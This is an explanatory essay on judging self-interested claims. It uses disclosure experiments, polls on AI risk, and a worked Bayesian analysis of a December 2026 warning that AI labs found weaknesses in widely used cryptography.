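In one experiment, 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received one adviser's written suggestion, and earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when their listeners guessed accurately. The rest earned more when their listeners guessed too high, and only some of those listeners were told this, in large bold type under the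 suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When the advisers knew that listeners would see the warning, they exaggerated by another $4. Listeners moved only about $2.50 further from the advice. Their average guess in the last column happens to be almost exactly right, because people tended to guess too low when nobody was misleading them. But individual guesses were more scattered, so the typical error grew.

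The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment with 261 people and four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they were paid for accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden reason to suggest high prices, and $255,000 when they had to write out that reason by hand.

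The experiments compared advisers who disclosed their interest with advisers who didn't. AI companies can't be compared this way, because everybody knows, for example, that Anthropic sells Claude. The experiments therefore can't show that openness makes system cards more slanted. But readers of system cards probably have the same difficulty as the listeners, who knew which way the adviser was leaning but not how far.

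Warning people about a source's motives may not stop its number from influencing them, either. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some of them read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who knows that Anthropic has reason to exaggerate may therefore still be influenced by "thousands of serious flaws" when judging what number is reasonable.

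Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when listeners learn the true answers afterwards or can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. By contrast, doctors who overprescribed opioids while taking money from the manufacturers could plausibly believe that their patients needed the drugs. Cain and Banker are defending Cain's earlier work against criticism, but their distinction is sound and matters for AI, because an inflated severity rating is much more like a doctor's sincere mistake than an obvious lie.

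### How the public has reacted to warnings about AI

By late 2026 most Americans seemed to take the warnings seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The same month, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

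They don't seem to have believed the warnings because they trusted the companies. According to Gallup (2026), Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 percent in a year. It can be sensible to believe people you distrust when what they say hurts their own interests. But someone who dislikes AI companies may also be ready to believe anything bad about AI, whoever says it. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't compare reactions to the same warning from different speakers.

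*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to showing how people respond to an argument. It surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions at Harvard in March, all about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

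Newcomers should move more than experts, since they have heard fewer of the arguments. The more worrying result is that none of them moved down. An event about a book with that title was likely to make a strong case for danger whether or not the danger was real, and newcomers may not have allowed for that. But the audience chose to come and was already worried, and the groups within it were small. The study also concerned authors' warnings about AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people treat a company's claim about one model.

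More encouragingly, warnings about the distant future don't seem to make readers lose their sense of proportion. Neuroscience News describes a 2025 experiment in which texts about existential threats made people more afraid of such threats, but they remained much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

### Journalists and commentators

Most novices never apply Goldman's cues to Anthropic or METR directly. They hear about both from a journalist, a newsletter writer or a colleague who follows the subject, so they mainly have to decide which of these people to rely on. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls such people knowledge intermediaries and argues that the public's trust in experts depends on them.

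Journalists are often novices too. Jon Kåre Time writes that they regularly report claims they can't verify and reasoning they aren't competent to review. They handle this by attributing the claims to a source. "Anthropic says its model found thousands of flaws" would be accurate even if the model had found only ten. The media scholar Matt Carlson points out that naming the source lets a reporter avoid deciding who is right. Several such articles may therefore add no evidence beyond the company's announcement.

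A good intermediary adds a check that could have contradicted the company's claim. A reporter might ask a software maintainer whether the flaw was serious, or read the footnotes of a company's technical account. Knowing how the field works matters more here than having a science degree. Collins thinks British journalists could have seen through the 1998 study that set off the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, because it described only a handful of children. Some children will be diagnosed with autism soon after the vaccine by coincidence, because of the age at which they receive it.

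Non-experts can test an intermediary on material that is easy to check. When a commentator summarizes an evaluator's report, the reader can compare the summary with the report's first page and see whether it omits an important qualification. Suppose a careful writer omits one in 10 percent of articles and a careless writer in 50 percent. If a reader initially thinks the writer is equally likely to be either kind and finds nothing missing in three articles, the chance that the writer is careful rises from 50 to about 85 percent. This check takes perhaps an hour, and the result helps the reader decide how much to trust the writer's later articles on evidence the reader can't check. It tests accuracy more than judgment, so it also helps to notice whether the writer ever reaches a conclusion that their regular readers won't like, as Mowshowitz did when he agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2.

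It is safer to follow several intermediaries who argue with each other than one who seems excellent. Anyone who read only Schneier's article on Project Glasswing, for instance, would have missed his reader's objection to it. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes a similar argument against relying on AI systems to check claims, since their mistakes may go unnoticed if nobody can contest them. The paper is about misinformation in general, but its argument applies especially to AI companies' claims, because a reader who asks Claude whether to believe Anthropic is consulting Anthropic's own product.

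## Combining the cues: the cryptography warning of December 2026

Even a good intermediary can add little when those who have the evidence won't publish it. This happened in the first week of December 2026, when the US government and then two frontier labs announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but wouldn't say which cryptography. Readers had to judge the claim from the motives and actions of the government and the labs, and from their connections with each other.

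### What the agencies and the companies said

Most secure connections on the internet depend on one of two mathematical problems being hard to solve. RSA depends on factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Governments and companies had planned to take several years to switch.

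On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Its notice cited discoveries by AI companies and described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

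Both could be true. A threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" might still be immediate for a few targets, or become widespread in a few years. The NSA's notice was meant for unusual readers. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that people who run military command systems may have to keep the same equipment going for decades. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

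Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

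Also on December 3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were behind the warning and that the labs' research had not broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the newspaper for the broader claim that RSA is unaffected. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the labs confirmed their involvement on December 5. Since the newspaper's sources were right about the labs' involvement, a reader has some reason to trust them about RSA.

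Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of December 5 that the flaws are mathematical, that NIST's new standards don't share them, and that the public is in no immediate danger. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name an algorithm and, as BagheeraAltered (2026) points out in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, they didn't say what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer.

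### Four claims in one warning

People who argued about "the warning" that week were often arguing about different claims:

1. Some widely used cryptography has a weakness that the public didn't know about.
2. AI models found it.
3. It matters in practice.
4. It poses no immediate threat.

Agencies in two countries have backed the claim that a weakness exists. Only the companies have described how AI was involved, and their wording was more careful than some of the coverage. They wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could mean that a model did all the work or that a mathematician used one as an assistant. Constantin writes that the companies confirmed their models had found the flaws, which is a slightly stronger claim.

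Whether the weakness matters depends on how much easier it makes an attack. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". Schneier added that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. They may call a system broken once someone finds an attack that takes much less work than it should.

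The best publicly known attack on a curve like P-256 takes roughly $2^{128}$ steps. An attacker who could do a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut the work to $2^{100}$ steps, cryptographers would be alarmed, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At $2^{80}$ steps it would take two weeks. Nobody has said publicly where the December findings lie between "slightly weaker" and "useless". *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the dire speculation that arose without this information, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

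### Interests and costs

The labs gain if people believe a weakness exists, because a model that helps to break codes sounds powerful. They also gain if people believe nobody is in immediate danger. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The labs don't want such research slowed, so it suits them to have a finding that is important enough to justify the research but not dangerous enough to justify restricting it. That description may be accurate, but readers should consider that the labs benefit from it.

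The NSA reads other countries' messages, so it loses something when it persuades the world to abandon weak encryption, which makes its warning more believable. But Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the agency as a malicious actor, and a suspicious reader might wonder whether it wants everyone to adopt algorithms it can already break. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. However, the NSA addressed it to the operators of America's own classified networks, and steering them towards an algorithm it knew to be weak would be very risky.

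Wang suspects that the NSA has known about a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015 or earlier, and is warning people now only because AI models can find it too. This is mostly speculation, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, but the weakness is real even if Wang is right.

The labs' promise to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027 is a costly signal, but the cost is fairly low. They would have had to switch within several years anyway, so the only extra cost is that of doing it sooner. Other companies have hurried too. BagheeraAltered reports that from March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will reject website certificates that depend on an issuer's P-256 key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, has moved its deadline for a full switch from 2029 to 2027.

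A better signal is a reported pause that the labs didn't advertise. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A company that keeps a pause quiet can't be doing it for publicity. Still, the sources may have wanted the work to resume, and a lab might comply with an NSA request without being convinced there was a good reason for it.

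### An open result and a secret one

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research on a different subject, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The research described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems. Before publishing, Anthropic had shown the work to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who judged it interesting but no threat to any cryptography in use. A novice could see that the cryptographers agreed with Anthropic without knowing any of the mathematics, and their agreement is a small reason to trust how Anthropic describes its own cryptographic results.

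Nobody outside a small circle can do the same for the secret findings. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know about them are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. Specialists' silence about these findings is therefore no evidence either way, although silence about a published result is mildly reassuring. NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards in a short statement on December 3, but it seems to have been referring to the published research.

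Outsiders therefore tried to work out the missing details from the guidance, in which the NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms and allowed others as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is an informed guess, since Valsorda maintains a respected cryptography library. Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified a larger curve and large RSA keys, so Hurst would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. If Hurst is right, the list has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and even an expert can learn little from it about whether there was an attack.

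Schneier's tip seems to support Valsorda, but he added it to a post published the day after Valsorda's analysis appeared, so his source may have read that analysis. The tip is strong evidence if the source had been briefed, but adds nothing if the source was relying on Valsorda. Chrome's decision is more useful evidence because it creates work for many websites and singles out this curve. It is probably reasonable to think elliptic curves are affected, but not to be sure of it.

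Some readers went much further. On the day of the notice, the forum post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026) called it "a pretty strong bit of evidence" that AI had shown factoring or elliptic-curve problems to be efficiently solvable, at least in theory. A commenter replied that it could equally be evidence of a practical quantum computer. An urgent notice would be likely under either explanation, and under much more ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

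### The odds that a weakness exists

The cues can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3 \times LR_4$$

Suppose that before December a reader put the chance of an undisclosed weakness like this at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. That isn't unreasonably high, since AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by then and Anthropic had already published an improved attack on a signature scheme.

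These numbers are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. If Anthropic had found a real weakness, it might say so publicly 50 percent of the time. If it hadn't, it might make the same claim 10 percent of the time, through error or exaggeration, which gives a ratio of 5. OpenAI and the NCSC also get a ratio of 5. The NSA might issue its warning 60 percent of the time if the weakness were real and 6 percent if it weren't, for a ratio of 10. Its ratio is higher because it employs many mathematicians and would be embarrassed by giving its own operators a false warning.

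A reader can multiply these ratios without adjustment only if the truth is the sole influence that the four speakers' verdicts share. The table shows how the result changes when they share other influences.

| Speaker | Fully independent | Partly dependent | Everyone repeats Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| NSA | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| NCSC | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Combined ratio | 1,250 | 90 | 5 |
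| Chance that the weakness exists | 99% | 91% | 36% |

The same four announcements can make the claim nearly certain or leave it more likely false than true. The middle column seems closest to what happened. The two labs are rivals and say they made their discoveries separately, but we have only their word for that, and they agreed on a joint text. They don't say whether they found the same weakness. If it was the same one, each discovery would strongly confirm the other.

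The NSA learned of the findings from the labs, but this matters less than it would for a judgment about risk, because a mathematician can check an attack by reading it, and sometimes by running it on a small example. The NSA could catch a mistake without having discovered the weakness itself, so its ratio falls only from 10 to 6. The NCSC's ratio falls so far because the agency heard about the discovery from the NSA and would probably have backed its closest partner whether or not British experts had looked at it. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that they had, but he didn't say so.

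The claim is about 13 times more likely to be false at 91 percent than at 99 percent. The starting point matters too, since a reader who began at 1 percent would end up at 48 percent with the ratios in the middle column. Readers who reach different answers can use the table to see whether they disagree about AI, the NSA or who talked to whom.

The research pause seems only about twice as likely if the weakness is real as if it isn't, because even if it isn't, the NSA might have asked for a pause to prevent future discoveries. Doubling the odds raises the probability that the weakness is real from 91 to 95 percent.

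The claim that AI did most of the work has to be less certain than the claim that a weakness exists, because the first can be true only if the second is. If a reader is 95 percent sure that the weakness exists and, assuming it does, 85 percent sure that a model did most of the work, the chance that both claims are true is about 81 percent.

### Double counting

Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as two, and it was very easy to do that week. OpenAI published the joint statement on its own website, with the two companies' names in the other order. The NSA signed both US notices. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice, but two of them were Anthropic and OpenAI. By the weekend, a reader could easily have seen ten headlines that seemed to confirm the weakness.

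If the reader gave each of the ten headlines a modest ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the chance of a weakness would rise from 10 percent to 99.98 percent. A reader who read one thorough article instead would have the same evidence but be far less certain.

The remedy is to trace where each speaker got their information and ask whether they could have found out if the original claim was wrong. A mathematician at the NSA could have, but a reporter rewriting the joint statement couldn't. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, is somewhere in between. He said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but a briefing may contain only conclusions. He later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

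Readers can also count evidence twice by including it in the starting estimate and again later. Rumours that AI was close to a breakthrough against encryption had been spreading since late November. A reader who raised the starting estimate to 10 percent because of those rumours shouldn't count them again. Readers can double count doubt too. Someone who distrusts the NSA should give its warning a lower ratio, but shouldn't also subtract 20 percentage points from the final answer for the same reason.

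If the NSA gets to see future findings before the public does, this problem will get worse for readers. The labs might announce only what the agency had approved, and the agency's allies would learn the rest from it. Several official statements could then all depend on a single judgment by the agency.

### What the reassurances are worth

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs' and the administration's statements of December 5 as coordinated, so their reassurances count as roughly one piece of evidence. It also quotes a US official as saying that people "don't need to hoard food", but an official who wanted to prevent a panic might deny an immediate threat even if there was one.

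Suppose that, if the weakness exists, there is a 10 percent chance that someone could use it against ordinary people within months. Officials might offer reassurance 50 percent of the time if that danger were real and 95 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the reassurance should then lower the chance of danger from 10 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

The agencies' actions are somewhat better evidence. The NCSC didn't bring forward its timetable, which gives organizations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive recommending "a measured approach" for most users. An agency that expected attacks on the public within months would probably have set an earlier date, though it might have hesitated for fear of revealing what it knew. Allowing for that possibility,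 the reader might lower their estimate to 3 or 4 percent.

### Belief and action

A reader doesn't have to settle what is true before deciding what to do. A precaution is worth taking if

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ is the loss that the precaution would prevent, and $C$ is what the precaution costs. Dividing both sides by $L$ shows how probable the harm needs to be. It has to exceed $C/L$.

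Suppose a small law firm can turn on post-quantum encryption during its next routine software update, for $1,000 of a technician's time. If somebody learns to break the old encryption, the change would save the firm from a leak of future client letters that would cost it $100,000. The update is worth doing if the chance of this is above 1 percent. (Letters that an attacker has already copied don't count towards $L$, because the update can't protect them.)

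The firm could instead replace all its equipment in an emergency over one weekend, for $40,000. Soghoian warns that rushed migrations can take important systems down. If there is a one in ten chance of a breakdown costing $200,000, that adds $20,000 to the expected cost, for a total of $60,000. The replacement would then be worthwhile only if the firm thought a damaging attack was more than 60 percent likely. A partner who thinks an attack is 20 percent likely should therefore approve the update and reject the emergency replacement. Advice to "take the warning seriously" or "ignore the hype" would not help that partner, because the right answer differs for the two precautions.

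Many people chose a more drastic precaution and sold their bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns what. The Rupture Brief reports that its price fell from about $59,600 on Tuesday to about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon. Suppose, to keep things simple, that an attack would soon make a coin worthless, and that without one the price would return to $59,600. Selling on Saturday would save $43,200 in the first case and give up $16,400 in the second. It pays on average only if

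$$p \times 43{,}200 > (1-p) \times 16{,}400$$

which means a probability above 27.5 percent. That is far above the 3 or 4 percent estimated earlier for a usable attack within months, while even 3 percent would be enough to justify the law firm's update.

A real price has many possible futures, and someone who can't afford to lose the money may sensibly sell at a lower probability. But by the time these people sold, the price already reflected the risk. On these assumptions, a price of $43,200 implies a 27.5 percent chance of collapse, so anyone who sold because of the news needed a reason to think that other traders had underestimated that chance. Tsai quotes a report that, hours after the government's warning, the owners of four wallets inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to a newer and more secure kind of address instead of selling.

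Most people can protect themselves with almost no effort. Whitehouse said that anyone who uses reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything, and that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has it. People who leave automatic updates on can stay undecided about the other claims.

### Believing every warning and dismissing every warning

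A reader can go wrong by believing every warning or by dismissing every one. Which habit costs more depends on the price of precautions. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true, each true one costs an unprepared organization $20,000, and a precaution prevents the whole loss. One organization acts on every warning, another never acts, and a third uses cues well enough to act on 80 percent of the true warnings and only 20 percent of the false ones.

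| Price of each precaution | Acts on every warning | Dismisses every warning | Uses the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $112,000 |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| $15,000 | $1,500,000 | $400,000 | $560,000 |

In this example, the cues help only when a precaution costs between about $1,200 and $10,000. Below that range, it is better to act on every warning, so judging them is a waste of effort. Above it, even a warning that passes the test isn't certain enough to act on. A careful estimate could therefore matter for the emergency weekend and the bitcoin sale, but not for the automatic update.

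The table leaves out some of the harm from false alarms. People who have scrambled for several tend to respond slowly to the next alarm, and an organization that is always in a hurry will sometimes break its own systems. The harm from dismissing warnings is harder to notice, because someone who dismisses all 100 is right 80 times and seems to have better judgment than a colleague who believes them all and is right 20 times. If each precaution costs $1,000, however, the person who dismisses every warning loses four times as much money as the colleague.
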